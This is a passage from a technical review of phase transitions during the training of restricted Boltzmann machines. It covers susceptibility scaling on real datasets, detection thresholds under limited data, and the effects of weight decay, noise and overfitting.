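The first two terms spread weight to neighbouring positions. The third holds back all weights equally, according to their total size, while the cubic term favours weights that are already large. Together they produce a stable peak about 4.5 positions wide at half its height. Both the uniform vector and the peak are stationary, but in this approximation the peak increases the log-likelihood by roughly a tenth more. The weights therefore break the symmetry between positions, although the data still have it.

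With three hidden units, the peaks settle at roughly equal distances around the ring, as the repulsion between units would suggest. With 100 units, they cover the whole ring. If all the peaks had the same shape and were evenly spaced, the modes of this weight matrix would again be waves around the whole ring, even though each unit's weights are localized.

A unit can also keep moving after the likelihood has stopped improving. In a single-unit RBM trained on a million configurations, the peak wandered around the ring like a diffusing particle. With three units, the peaks wandered together and the distances between them stayed the same. We can therefore learn little about the data from a peak's position, although we can learn about the data from its width.

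Specialisation can also be partial. In a second experiment, each of the 100 positions carried one of ten angles, and neighbouring positions tended to have similar angles. A single hidden unit became selective for angle with more than about 3,000 training configurations, but for position only with more than about 50,000. Like the teacher-student results, these come from separate runs with different amounts of data, so they do not show that a unit learns angle before position during training.

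### What an inspector of single units would see

Suppose 100 Gaussian hidden units are trained on the two-pattern data with κ = 0.4 and T = 0.4, and each unit's weights are displayed as a picture. Before the first direction has grown, all the pictures look like noise. Around the first transition, they turn into copies of η¹ with different contrast, about half of them inverted. About eight of the 100 have less than a tenth of the typical contrast and look almost blank. Because all the pictures are copies of the same pattern, 99 of the units can appear redundant.

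The pictures then change gradually, long before the samples do. When the mode along η² is a tenth as strong as the mode along η¹, half the units are still within 6 degrees of η¹, but about six units, mostly ones that looked faint, already point closer to η² than to η¹. These units grew at the same rates as all the others, and they look like early specialists in η² only because they started with very little of η¹.

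After the second transition, the units spread out over the plane of η¹ and η². At the end of training, about 12 of the 100 lie within 5 degrees of a pattern or its negative. Random starting weights produce about this many without any tendency to specialise, so a few units that resemble patterns are evidence of specialisation only if there are clearly more of them than chance would give.

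## Does the cascade appear on real data?

Bachtis and colleagues found signs of the cascade in all three real datasets they tried: human genomes, handwritten digits and photographs of faces. The evidence is strongest for the first transition, because they measured how it changes with the number of units. For the later transitions, they have similar curves but did not compare networks of different sizes. Real data also depart from the derivations because the patterns are not known in advance, the clusters may differ in size, and the network needs biases.

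### The data and the networks

The genome data come from the 1000 Genomes Project. Each vector describes one person at 805 sites, with a 1 for a mutation relative to a reference sequence and a 0 for none. The digits come from MNIST, and the faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used here in black and white. All the networks are RBMs with 0/1 units in both layers.

| Data | Visible units | Hidden units | Hidden units per visible unit |
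|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes | 201, 402, 805 | 25, 50, 100 | 0.12 |
| MNIST | 14×14, 19×19, 28×28, 39×39, 56×56 | 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 | about 1.3 |
| CelebA | 45×45, 64×64, 90×90, 128×128 | 125, 250, 500, 1,000 | 0.06 |

Training used persistent contrastive divergence with 100 Gibbs steps per update. This takes more computation than the usual 1 to 10 steps, but the theory concerns the model's true distribution, and short chains can drift away from it.

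The networks vary in size because, as with the magnet, a steep rise in a single network's susceptibility could be a rounded-off transition or just a quick change. The peak in susceptibility keeps growing as units are added only if there is a transition.

Bachtis and colleagues resized the images with a standard function. A genome is a one-dimensional sequence, so they replaced each group of three neighbouring sites with its majority value, moving along two sites at a time, which halves the length.

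Resizing roughly reproduces the single-pattern theory's assumption that the variance along a pattern grows in proportion to the number of units, because a pen stroke that covers a tenth of the image covers a tenth of the pixels at any resolution. But resizing adds no information. An MNIST digit at 56×56 pixels has four times as many pixels as the original but no more detail, so the comparison shows what happens when more units carry the same pattern, not what would happen with richer data.

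### Why the critical singular value should be 4

If the units are ±1 and the weight matrix has a single mode of strength ω, then near the transition the visible units behave like a Mattis model with β = ω², so the critical point is at ω = 1.

To convert to 0/1 units, write v = (1 + s)/2 and h = (1 + τ)/2, where s and τ are ±1. Then

vWh = (W/4)(sτ + s + τ + 1)

A weight of W between 0/1 units couples them as strongly as a weight of W/4 between ±1 units. For a 0/1 network with singular value w, the effective inverse temperature is β = w²/16, and the critical value is w = 4.

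The conversion also leaves terms that contain only s or only τ, which act as fields. They cancel only if the biases have the right values, for example bᵢ = −½ Σₐ Wᵢₐ for the visible units, so a 0/1 network needs nonzero biases to behave like the bias-free networks in the derivations.

The susceptibility below the transition follows from the variance formula of the linear RBM, sᵥ²/(1 − sᵥ²sₕ²w²). A 0/1 unit that is on half the time has variance 1/4, so

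χ = (1/4)/(1 − w²/16) = 4/(16 − w²)

The paper reaches the same final expression, with the square of the critical value in place of 16, but its intermediate step is too large by a factor of 16. The paper explains the 4 by saying that 0/1 units have four times the susceptibility of ±1 units, but they have a quarter of it. The fits use the correct formula.

### What the biases change

In their fits, Bachtis and colleagues used critical values of 4 for CelebA, 4.45 for MNIST and 5.25 for the genomes. They attribute shifts away from 4 to the biases, which they expected to raise the critical point slightly. That description suits MNIST better than the genomes, where the effective β at the transition is 1.72 instead of 1.

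The variance formula shows why biases have this effect. A bias that keeps a unit mostly on or mostly off reduces its variance below 1/4, and a unit that varies less also responds less to the others. The denominator of the formula reaches zero at

w = 1/(sᵥsₕ)

which is 4 when both standard deviations are ½ and larger otherwise. If the hidden units are balanced, a critical value of 4.45 corresponds to visible units that are on about 28% of the time, or off 28% of the time. For 5.25 the figure is about 18%. That is believable for digits on an empty background, but the paper doesn't compare the fitted values with the actual averages of the units.

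With balanced hidden units, the formula also keeps its 4:

χ = 4/(w_c² − w²)

where w_c is the shifted critical value. The comparison with MNIST therefore has only one adjustable number. With w_c = 4.45 the predicted susceptibility is about 1 at w = 4 and 9 at w = 4.4. The measured curves follow the formula closer to the critical point as the networks get larger, as they should.

All this assumes that the biases have no component along the learned direction. Such a component would favour one of the two clusters and round off the transition in networks of any size. The measurements rule out a component large enough to flatten the curves in the networks tested, but not a smaller one.

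### How the genome samples split

The genome network gives the most direct view of the cascade. Its data form separate clusters that correspond to people's continental origin. During training, the singular values rise in sharp steps, one after another. Bachtis and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from the model at several points in training and projected them onto the first two visible directions of the weights.

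At first the samples form a single Gaussian cloud. As the first singular value grows past 4, the cloud splits in two along the first direction. When the second singular value emerges, the cloud splits again along the second direction. The samples remain Gaussian along directions the network has not yet learned, because a projection onto a random direction is a sum of many unrelated terms.

The projections show the order of events, but not that the splits are sharp. They also show the first split near 4, while the scaling analysis of the same data requires 5.25. A plot of samples at a handful of training times is too coarse to decide between the two values.

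### Measuring the susceptibility

For each network, Bachtis and colleagues selected about 1,000 points in training, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They started 1,000 chains from random configurations in the least trained model, ran 1,000 Gibbs steps, and used the final configurations to start the chains in the next model. They then used the samples to compute the susceptibility along each mode.

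They then repeated the measurement backwards, starting from the most trained model with every visible unit set to 1, so that all chains began in the same cluster. If the chains were getting stuck, the two directions would produce different results. The two measurements agreed in the critical region, so the rise in susceptibility there is unlikely to come from poor sampling.

On MNIST at its original size, the susceptibility of the first mode rises sharply as its singular value approaches 4. The susceptibilities of the following modes rise later, in steps that match those in their singular values.

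### The comparison across sizes

The Curie-Weiss magnet predicts how curves from different sizes should be related. Near its critical point, a magnetization m has a weight of about exp(N[(β − 1)m²/2 − m⁴/12]). Substituting m = x/N^(1/4) turns this into

exp( √N (β − 1) x²/2 − x⁴/12 )

The size and the temperature now appear only in the combination √N(β − 1). Since χ = N⟨m²⟩ = √N⟨x²⟩, the ratio χ/√N must be the same function of √N(β − 1) at every size, so the curves for different sizes should coincide when we plot χ/√N against √N(β − 1). This is called finite-size scaling. Bachtis and colleagues apply it with √(NᵥNₕ) as the size, w²/16 as β, and the fitted critical point in place of 1, where Nᵥ and Nₕ are the numbers of visible and hidden units.

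At the critical point itself, χ should grow as the square root of the size. The datasets test this over quite different ranges:

| Data | Smallest and largest √(NᵥNₕ) | Predicted growth of χ at the critical point |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes | 71 and 284 | 2.0 times |
| MNIST | 221 and 3,542 | 4.0 times |
| CelebA | 503 and 4,048 | 2.8 times |

A magnet of another class would behave differently. In the two-dimensional Ising magnet, where each unit interacts only with its neighbours on a grid, χ at the critical point grows as the size to the power 0.875, which would give about elevenfold growth over the MNIST range. *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm* (Prat Pou, Romero and colleagues, 2026) recovers the exponents behind the 0.875 with a similar comparison of grid sizes. An RBM connects every visible unit to every hidden unit, with no special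 link between neighbouring pixels, so training it on two-dimensional images need not produce grid-like behaviour.

The rescaled MNIST curves coincide in the critical region, most closely for the largest networks. The CelebA and genome curves also collapse with the same exponents. For CelebA, Bachtis and colleagues used the susceptibility of the hidden layer instead of that of the visible layer, but the two should diverge at the same point.

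This collapse is the best evidence that the first transition is real and in the same class as the magnet's. They fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the critical point, so the collapse could have failed. But they didn't fit the exponents or show how well other values would collapse the data. The genome test is much weaker than the MNIST test because it has only three sizes and the predicted change is only a factor of two.

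### Are the later transitions of the same kind?

The evidence for the later transitions comes from one set of curves. Bachtis and colleagues plotted the susceptibility of each of the first ten MNIST modes against that mode's singular value. All ten curves rise in nearly the same way, with critical points that vary slightly between modes but stay near 4. Bachtis and colleagues conclude that the later transitions may also be mean-field, but in the published abstract they claim mean-field exponents only for the first transition.

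One reason for this caution is that a rise in the variance along a later mode need not mean that a cluster is about to split. Once the samples have formed clusters, that variance can include some of the distance between them, unless the mode is exactly perpendicular to the direction separating them. A comparison across sizes would help, but the paper reports one only for the first mode.

In the mean-field theory of Decelle and colleagues, modes with Gaussian entries compete so strongly that a weaker mode cannot condense until it is as strong as the strongest one. The thresholds in the curves stay near 4 for ten modes, which suggests that the MNIST modes interfere with each other much less than Gaussian modes would.

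In an earlier experiment, Decelle and Furtlehner trained an RBM with 500 hidden units on MNIST at a very low learning rate. At an intermediate stage, the weights contained many learned directions, but the samples reproduced only one of the learned features. This looks less favourable to the cascade, but it has two possible explanations. The modes could have been competing, or the other modes could have left the noise band but still been below 4. Later in training, the samples overlapped with combinations of modes, so any competition was temporary.

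### Hysteresis under an applied field

The susceptibility rises before the samples split. To check what happens afterwards, Bachtis and colleagues looked for hysteresis. They took the CelebA network with 128×128 pixels at the points in training where its first singular value was 4, 4.4 and 5, and added a field along the first visible direction u:

E(field) = E − h Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ

They raised h in small steps from zero to a maximum, lowered it to minus that maximum, and brought it back to zero. Each step started from the configurations reached in the previous one.

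Beyond the transition, the magnetization of the CelebA samples followed one path out and a different path back, as in a magnet below its critical temperature. The two paths would coincide if the samples formed a single cloud. Bachtis and colleagues also saw the paths differ in other datasets and sizes.

A sampler that is too slow also produces a loop, even without separate clusters. The sweep was therefore repeated at several speeds, from 10 Gibbs steps per field value to 1,000 and beyond. The loops show that a barrier separates two groups of samples. The jumps between the groups are discontinuous, but the field causes them, and training applies no such sweep.

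### Separate clusters or one broad cloud

The hysteresis in CelebA should be weighed against a later paper, *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Béreux, Decelle and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the cascade study. Béreux and colleagues projected several datasets onto their first two principal directions. The genomes form three distant groups, and images of only the digits 0 and 1 form two. CelebA and the full MNIST set each form one fairly compact cloud. Béreux and colleagues argue that learning the first modes of these two datasets does not split the distribution into isolated parts. They use this to explain why a method for skipping the first transitions helped on the clustered datasets but did little for the other two.

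The two findings can both hold if the split in the CelebA model is an intermediate state. A bias-free binary network with a single mode can't produce a large variance along that mode without splitting its samples, even if the data have no gap in the middle. A network with hidden biases and more modes can produce the variance in other ways. In the same study, networks with biases and only a few modes approximately reproduced every dataset, including the faces. The samples could therefore split early in training and merge again as the network learns the true shape of the data. The hysteresis test stops at a singular value of 5, so it would not detect the merging.

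A split in the samples is therefore not by itself evidence of two groups in the data. The genome data does contain such groups, but with faces the first transition may only reflect how a binary network begins to represent a broad direction.

Some data also seem to produce first-order transitions instead of the cascade's continuous ones. *Exact Training of Restricted Boltzmann Machines on Intrinsically Low Dimensional Data* (2021) reports first-order transitions during standard training and counts them among the reasons it fails on such data. Its test cases were simple synthetic datasets that vary along only one or two directions. Three examples are too few to show how common continuous transitions are.

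### The alignment with the principal directions is temporary

In the genome network, the first two visible directions of the weights match the first two principal directions of the data for a while, then diverge from them as training continues. Bachtis and colleagues call this a limitation of current theory and suggest that the network finds better patterns for encoding the data.

Decelle and Furtlehner followed the same change in the hidden units of their MNIST network. Early on, the weights of most hidden units, viewed as images, resembled principal directions that extend over the whole digit. By the end, each unit's weights were concentrated on a small area, and the network's samples looked like digits. The late features resemble those of independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources instead of directions of high variance. It is still unclear how much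 this depends on the dataset.

Because the directions move, the principal directions of the data can predict the first few transitions but not necessarily the later ones. By the time a tenth mode condenses, the network may already be combining the earlier ones. The susceptibility curves avoid this problem because they use the current modes of the weights instead of the principal directions.

### Cheaper training keeps the sequence

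Bachtis and colleagues also trained MNIST networks with only 10 Gibbs steps per update. One version used contrastive divergence, and the other started the chains from random configurations at every update. In both, the modes still emerged in sequence and the susceptibilities rose in turn. The timing changed, and the susceptibility along the learned directions was often weaker.

They conclude that the cascade does not depend on the training scheme or on the chains having reached equilibrium. The evidence supports this for the order of events in these two schemes, but not for the exponents, because the comparison across sizes uses only the networks trained with 100 steps. The weaker signal is not surprising, since chains need the most steps to settle in the critical region.

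### Later studies by other groups

Nobody seems to have repeated the size comparison on real data. The closest independent study is *Exploring the Energy Landscape of RBMs* (2025), in which Toledo-Marin, Maiti and colleagues trained RBMs with 500, 784, 1,200 and 3,000 hidden units on MNIST, five of each size. They rewrote the energy as a sum of terms, one for each singular value, and tracked the average position of the test images and of the model's samples along each mode.

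They find that the free energy for the strongest mode changes from a single well to a double well early in training, at all four hidden-layer sizes. One well is deeper than the other, as a field along the learned direction would produce.

This supports the first split and weakens the comparison with a symmetric magnet. It doesn't refute the scaling result, because a weak enough field would leave the measured curves nearly unchanged. Toledo-Marin and colleagues also infer the double well from average positions and an approximate formula, and all their networks have 784 visible units, so we can't tell from their study how sharp the change is or whether it happens at a singular value of 4.

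They also found that rotating the directions with the largest singular values in a trained network changed the whole image, while rotating only weaker ones had local effects. This agrees with the order in the cascade, where the directions that involve many pixels come first.

Prat Pou and colleagues kept the weights of two trained MNIST networks fixed and varied the temperature, with 1/T = 1 corresponding to the network as trained. A network with 500 hidden units, taken at an early stage of training, had a transition at 1/T of about 0.8, so the network as trained was already on the ordered side. A fully trained network with 20 hidden units had two transitions, at 1/T near 1 and 1.5. This network was small enough that they could check the samplers against exact values.

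So trained networks have distinct phases, and the small network is close to a boundary between them. But changing the temperature multiplies all weights and biases by the same factor, whereas training strengthens one direction after another. Béreux and colleagues point out that in clustered data, changing the temperature often causes discontinuous transitions where training passes through continuous ones. Prat Pou and colleagues averaged all units instead of measuring the overlap with a mode, so their curves do not show which direction condenses at each transition.

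## How do limited data, noise and weight decay change the cascade?

The derivations of the cascade use the true correlations of the data. A finite dataset gives only estimates of these correlations, and the errors in the estimates look like extra directions. If a real direction is too weak to stand out among these, an RBM cannot learn it, however long it trains. With noise and weight decay during training, the weights can also contain a direction that never appears in the samples.

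### The weakest direction an RBM can detect

Xu and colleagues calculate this limit for the signals-plus-noise data of their experiments on specialised units. Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model. In symbols, a data vector is

x = Σₐ sₐuₐeₐ + z

The unit vector eₐ is the direction of signal a, sₐ is its strength, and uₐ is a random sign drawn separately for each data vector. The noise z has variance 1 on every visible unit. The true variance is therefore 1 + sₐ² along signal a and 1 in every direction perpendicular to the signals. With unlimited data, the growth rate would be positive along every signal and zero in those perpendicular directions.

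With limited data, the measured variances differ from the true ones. Consider the case where the data are αN vectors of pure noise on N visible units, with a true variance of 1 in every direction. Here α is the data load. For large N and α above 1, the variances along the measured principal directions fill the range from (1 − 1/√α)² to (1 + 1/√α)², called the Marchenko-Pastur bulk. At α = 2, it extends from 0.09 to 2.91.

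A signal produces a measured direction above this bulk only if

α s⁴ > 1

Researchers call this the BBP threshold, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who described the transition in 2005. Below it, the leading measured direction has almost no overlap with the signal. Standard formulas give the following values at α = 2, where the threshold is s = 0.84:

| Signal strength s | True variance | Measured variance | Angle between measured and true direction |
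|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | inside the bulk | about 90° |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 55° |
| 1.68 | 3.83 | 4.51 | 27° |
| 3 | 10 | 10.56 | 14° |

A signal just above the threshold initially grows only slightly faster than the strongest accidental direction. At s = 1, their initial growth rates are 2.00 and 1.91, so an RBM with many hidden units would learn the two at almost the same time.

### Why the RBM has the same threshold

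The argument of Xu and colleagues starts from the log-likelihood in its simplified form for very many visible units. For a single ±1 hidden unit without biases, its average per data vector is

⟨ln cosh y⟩(data) − q/2

Here y = (1/√N) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ is the input to the hidden unit and q = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ² is the average squared weight. With several hidden units, the second term becomes the logarithm of an average over hidden configurations, which a computer can evaluate exactly for around 20 units. The simplification holds for any data, as long as q stays bounded as N grows.

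For small weights, ln cosh y is about y²/2, and the objective reduces to (q/2)(V − 1), where V is the measured variance along the weight vector. This is the earlier growth law with measured variances in place of true ones, so variance that arises by chance in the sample has the same effect as variance from a signal.

To find the threshold, Xu and colleagues train the RBM with approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose fixed points are exactly the stationary points of the simplified objective. Near zero weights, the algorithm amounts to repeated multiplication by the measured correlation matrix, which picks out the leading measured direction. Learning therefore begins at the BBP threshold, regardless of the number of hidden units. No method could distinguish the signals from the noise below this threshold, so the RBM is optimal in this sense. They expect the same threshold for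 ordinary gradient descent and support this with simulations rather than a proof.

One simulation used an RBM with 4,000 visible units and two hidden units, and 8,000 data vectors containing two signals, one half as strong as the other. The data load is 2, so a signal needs a strength of at least 2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.84 to be learned. The weaker signal reaches this only when the stronger one has a strength of 1.68. When the stronger signal's strength is between 0.84 and 1.68, the RBM can learn only one direction, even though it has two hidden units.

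The amount of data needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the signal's strength, so a signal half as strong needs 16 times as much data. For 4,000 visible units, a signal of strength 1 needs more than 4,000 data vectors and one of strength 0.5 needs more than 64,000. Adding data therefore makes directions learnable in the same order as training longer does, strongest first, but longer training can't make up for missing data.

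### What the exact description of gradient descent adds

The growth law treats the data as a fixed table of correlations and barely describes what happens once the weights are large. Xu and colleagues also derive equations for the full course of gradient descent at a finite data load. As N grows, the joint statistics of the true and learned weights at each step follow a random process with only as many components as there are hidden units. The process depends on all earlier steps because every update reuses the same data vectors, and the weights gradually become correlated with the noise in those vectors. The equations give the overlap with each signal after any number of steps without the need to train a large network, and their predictions agree with the paper's simulations.

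The equations cover a number of steps that stays fixed as N goes to infinity. But from a random start, the weights need on the order of log N steps to overlap noticeably with any signal, for the same reason that the cascade has a waiting time. The exact description therefore applies only after the weights have escaped the random start, or if they already overlap with the signals at the start.

Thériault and others had predicted that a student sampling from the posterior at zero temperature is in a spin-glass phase and cannot infer anything, whereas Xu and colleagues find that maximum-likelihood training always has the BBP threshold. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the objective. Lowering the student's temperature to zero maximizes the alignment between the data and the hidden units' weights rather than the likelihood. The two approaches agree when teacher and student have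 equal temperatures. The onset given earlier for uncorrelated patterns, α = 1/(β*β)², then becomes αs⁴ = 1 with s = β*.

The signals here are as weak as the teacher patterns described earlier. A few ±1 hidden units with weights of this size shift the mean of each visible unit by an amount of order 1/√N, so the samples never have a macroscopic overlap with a signal. The BBP threshold is therefore a transition in the weights, like detachment, and gives no information about condensation. It hardly restricts learning from strongly clustered data. In the single-pattern example at β = 1.4, one data vector already matches the pattern or its negative on about 91% of the units. Limited data matter for the weaker directions learned later.

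### Detachment under noise and weight decay

Tulinski and colleagues can follow both detachment and condensation in their spherical Boltzmann machine, where the squares of the N units add up to N. For K data vectors, the symmetric coupling matrix W changes according to

dW/dt = ½(C − (K/N)⟨xxᵀ⟩(model)) − (γ/2)W + noise

In this formula, C is the sum of xxᵀ/N over the data vectors, so its eigenvalues c₁ > c₂ > … add up to K. Weight decay, γ, constantly pulls the weights towards zero. η sets the amount of noise, and a larger η means less noise. This noise can come from estimating the gradient on small batches.

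Noise and weight decay alone produce a band of eigenvalues between −2/√(γη) and 2/√(γη). As long as the samples spread evenly over the sphere, the model term has no noticeable effect, and the data add a component of strength

θₖ(t) = (cₖ/γ)(1 − exp(−γt/2))

along the k-th data direction. Without hidden units, this component starts to grow immediately. An eigenvalue leaves the band when θₖ exceeds 1/√(γη), which is a BBP threshold with training noise in the role of sampling noise. Solving for the time gives

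tₖ = −(2/γ) ln(1 − √(γ/η)/cₖ)

If cₖ is smaller than √(γ/η), the component stops growing before it reaches the threshold and the eigenvalue never detaches.

For γ = 2 and η = 8, the threshold √(γ/η) is 0.5 and the band ends at 0.5. Three data vectors with eigenvalues 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4 give:

| Data eigenvalue c | Detachment time | Final eigenvalue of W | Squared overlap of its eigenvector with the data direction |
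|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.375 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | never | 0.50 | 0 |

The weights have learned two directions, one after the other, but the samples still show no structure. With noise this weak, the samples condense only when the strongest component reaches θ = 1, and weight decay holds that component at c₁/γ = 0.8.

Reducing the weight decay to γ = 0.5 removes this obstacle. The first two eigenvalues detach at t = 0.68 and t = 1.15, and θ₁ reaches 1 at t = 1.50. If the sampler keeps up with the weights, the samples condense at that time. The second eigenvalue still detaches before the samples condense along the first direction, so counting detached eigenvalues would overestimate the number of transitions in the samples.

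### The phases of the trained model

After long training with a fast sampler, the outcome depends on γ, η and the data eigenvalues. The table uses the same three eigenvalues as before. The last column gives the share of a sample's squared length that lies along the leading eigenvectors of W.

| Setting | γ | η | Weights | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong decay, much noise | 3 | 1 | not aligned with the data | spread evenly | 0% |
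| Strong decay, little noise | 2 | 8 | aligned, two eigenvalues above the band | spread almost evenly | 0% |
| Weak decay, little noise | 0.5 | 8 | aligned, all three above the band | condensed | 35% |
| Weak decay, more noise | 0.5 | 0.8 | partly aligned, all eigenvalues within the band | condensed | 37% |
| Weak decay, very much noise | 0.5 | 0.1 | not aligned | condensed along a random direction | 78% |

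The fourth row shows that detachment does not always come before condensation. The samples there have condensed along directions related to the data, but the eigenvalues alone don't show this because none stands out from the noise. In the last row, noise alone makes the couplings strong enough for condensation, so the samples have strong structure unrelated to the data.

The second row has a counterpart in models that people use. Tulinski and colleagues trained Potts Boltzmann machines, whose units have more than two states, on protein sequences. With enough regularization, the coupling matrix contained modes aligned with the strongest directions of the data, but these modes were nearly absent from the generated sequences. Lowering the sampling temperature after training restored them. In the spherical example with γ = 2, multiplying the couplings by 1.25 would raise the strongest component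 from 0.8 to 1, just enough for the samples to condense along it. The agreement with the protein models is only qualitative, and Tulinski and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may contribute in large models.

As weight decay strengthens, a model's error can fall, rise and then fall again, a form of double descent. One test measured this error as the distance between the student's distribution and the teacher's, using a teacher that had a single strong direction and supplied two data vectors. With moderate training noise, the distance was smallest at a γ where the student condenses along the teacher's direction, rose to a peak at the condensation threshold γ = c₁, and then fell again. Beyond the threshold, the samples have no overlap with the teacher's direction, so the second fall doesn't come from better learning. Stronger decay only shrinks the random structure that training noise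 has put into the weights.

### Why the leading modes can merge

If each direction had its own fixed threshold, it would condense whenever its component cₖ/γ exceeded 1. With little noise, that would mean γ below 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4 for the three directions in the example. The solution of Tulinski and colleagues gives different values after the first:

| Direction | Condenses alone below γ = | Condenses in the full model below γ = |
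|---|---|---|
| c = 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| c = 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| c = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The difference comes from the fixed length of the samples. For given couplings, the samples condense only along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The model term then holds that eigenvalue down, while the second keeps growing, limited only by weight decay. If the second overtook the first, the samples would switch to the second direction, and the model term would hold that eigenvalue down and release the first. The two therefore settle at the same value, and the samples overlap with both directions. At γ = 0.5 and η = 8, the first two eigenvalues are both 1.71. The third is 1.11, which is above the band's edge of 1.0, but the samples do not condense along its direction.

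The directions still join in order of strength as weight decay falls, but the samples don't split into more clusters. When two leading eigenvalues are equal, the energy doesn't favour any point over another in the plane of their eigenvectors, and the samples can spread around a ring.

Whether ±1 units behave this way depends on how strongly their modes compete. In the MNIST susceptibility curves of Bachtis and colleagues, the thresholds look more separate than merged. The spherical result is therefore a reason for caution about models with a strong global constraint, but it does not apply to every cascade.

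### Modes that emerge in order when the model term is exact

The weights can still learn directions one after another despite merging. Decelle and Furtlehner (2019), in *Gaussian-Spherical Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, show this for an RBM with Gaussian visible units and a hidden vector of fixed length. This network's modes, unlike those of the linear RBM, interact because they share the hidden vector's length.

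For this network, the condensation threshold depends on the whole set of singular values. If L is the size of the system (the geometric mean of the numbers of visible and hidden units), the samples condense when the squared length of the hidden vector, divided by L, exceeds roughly

(1/L) Σₖ 1/(w₁² − wₖ²)

where w₁ is the largest singular value and the sum includes the other modes. A leading mode that has moved away from the rest makes every term smaller, so detachment brings condensation closer. Only the strongest mode condenses, and the samples then form two groups along it. If several modes share the largest singular value, the samples lie on a sphere in the space of those modes, which for two modes is the ring described above.

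Decelle and Furtlehner train the network without sampling errors by using weight matrices in which every singular value occurs twice. The partition function then becomes a finite sum that a computer can evaluate to any precision, and they integrate the training equations numerically. The modes emerge from the Marchenko-Pastur bulk of the singular values in order of importance, two at a time because each singular value occurs twice.

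This is useful evidence because neither a small-weight approximation nor a slow sampler can have caused the sequence. However, it concerns detachment, and the network can represent only rather specific data. With a single hidden vector of fixed length, the network also has much less freedom than the genome or MNIST networks, which have separate ±1 units.

### Overfitting by the weakest directions

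Limited data also do damage at the other end of the spectrum, where the variances are small. Catania and colleagues study this in their Gaussian model with directly interacting units, p(x) ∝ exp(−½xᵀJx). Along each principal direction, the coupling eigenvalue J follows

dJ/dt = 1/J − V

where V is the measured variance, and time is in units set by the learning rate. The coupling settles at 1/V, so a direction with little variance has a large coupling. Starting from J = 0, it takes a time of about 1.4/V² to reach 90% of its final value.

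In the pure-noise data from the beginning of this section, every true variance is 1, so every correct coupling is also 1. At a data load of 2, however, the measured variances range from 0.09 to 2.91.

| Measured variance | Final coupling | Time at which the coupling is correct | Time to reach 90% of the final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.91 | 0.34 | never | 0.17 |
| 0.09 | 11.7 | 0.53 | 190 |

The direction with the largest variance is wrong almost at once, but only by 0.66. The direction with the smallest variance passes the correct value early, then continues for a very long time towards a value nearly twelve times too large. If we stop at t = 0.53, all the couplings lie between 0.34 and 1. Early stopping works here because the directions with the largest errors in their couplings are also the slowest to learn.

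Catania and colleagues test the idea on synthetic data with 100 units. Its spectrum resembles those of real datasets, and 90% of its true variances are below 1. With few data vectors, the large eigenvalues are nearly correct and the small ones are too small. When they computed the MNIST spectrum from 1,000 images instead of the full dataset, the small eigenvalues similarly dropped while many of the large ones barely changed.

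During training, the error in the inferred couplings first falls, then rises as the model fits the weak directions. In a control experiment, Catania and colleagues replaced the measured eigenvalues with the true ones but kept the measured eigenvectors, and the late rise almost disappeared. Most of the overfitting therefore comes from errors in the eigenvalues rather than the eigenvectors.

This damage is hard to see in the samples. Their covariance reaches roughly its best accuracy well before the couplings do, and it stays there while the couplings deteriorate. Directions with small variance contribute little to the samples even when their couplings are badly wrong. The likelihood of new data peaks at a different time from the couplings' accuracy, so it can't be used to find when the couplings are best either. The problem matters mainly to people who infer interactions between genes or proteins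 from the couplings, rather than those who only want realistic samples.

### Correcting the measured spectrum

Penalizing large couplings can prevent much of this overfitting, but choosing the best penalty requires knowing the true couplings, as does choosing the best stopping time. Catania and colleagues therefore also correct the spectrum before training, in two ways. The first uses random matrix theory to estimate how much each eigenvalue is distorted. The second computes the spectrum on smaller and smaller subsets of the data and extrapolates each eigenvalue to an infinite dataset, assuming its error is inversely proportional to the number of data vectors. Both worked nearly as well as the best possible penalty without using the true couplings.

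For one type of penalty, the theory even predicts performance on new data from the training data alone. If E is the average of xᵀJx per unit, then in a large system

E(new) = E(training)/(1 − E(training)/α)

Without a penalty, E(training) is 1 at the end of training, so E(new) is 2 at a data load of 2. Catania and colleagues think the relation between E(training) and E(new) could be useful for other energy-based models, but they have not tested this.

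They tested the account of overfitting on a Boltzmann machine with ±1 units, trained on samples from an 8×8 grid of magnets that interact with their neighbours, at high temperature. The final coupling eigenvalue for a direction with variance V is approximately 1 − 1/V, so directions with variance below 1 have negative eigenvalues, which can be large in magnitude. The model again learned these directions last. When data were scarce, learning them made the inferred couplings less accurate but hardly affected the samples. The extrapolation method still helped. The approximate formula reproduced the order and the separation of time scales but not the exact values, because it leaves out the constraint that the square of a ±1 unit is always 1.

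An RBM is partly protected from this kind of overfitting. In a linear RBM, modes along low-variance directions decay, so the model doesn't fit the couplings along them. But it is not protected against accidental directions whose measured variances exceed its threshold, and at a data load of 2 those variances reach 2.91. In a binary RBM, more of these directions exceed the threshold as it falls. Catania and colleagues cite earlier work on RBMs in which the inferred couplings also became less accurate late in training.

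A learned direction can become undetectable again later in training. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) analyses a simplified teacher-student model in which some directions of the data are much faster to learn than others. If the signal is weak, no eigenvalue of the learned weights leaves the noise band. If it is strong, one leaves and stays out. If its strength is intermediate, an eigenvalue leaves the band and later returns, so the weights show the signal only for part of training. Counting the detached modes at the end of training can therefore miss a direction that was visible earlier, though this result comes from a model that is not an RBM and has no samples that could condense.

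## What do the transitions cost in training, and how can they be crossed?

Each transition makes the network harder to sample. As a mode approaches its critical point, a Gibbs chain needs more and more steps to become independent of its starting state, which physicists call critical slowing down. Once the samples have split into clusters, the chain can also get stuck in one of them. Training needs fresh samples at every update to estimate the model term of the gradient, so the estimate is worst when the network is learning a feature.

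### Why chains slow down

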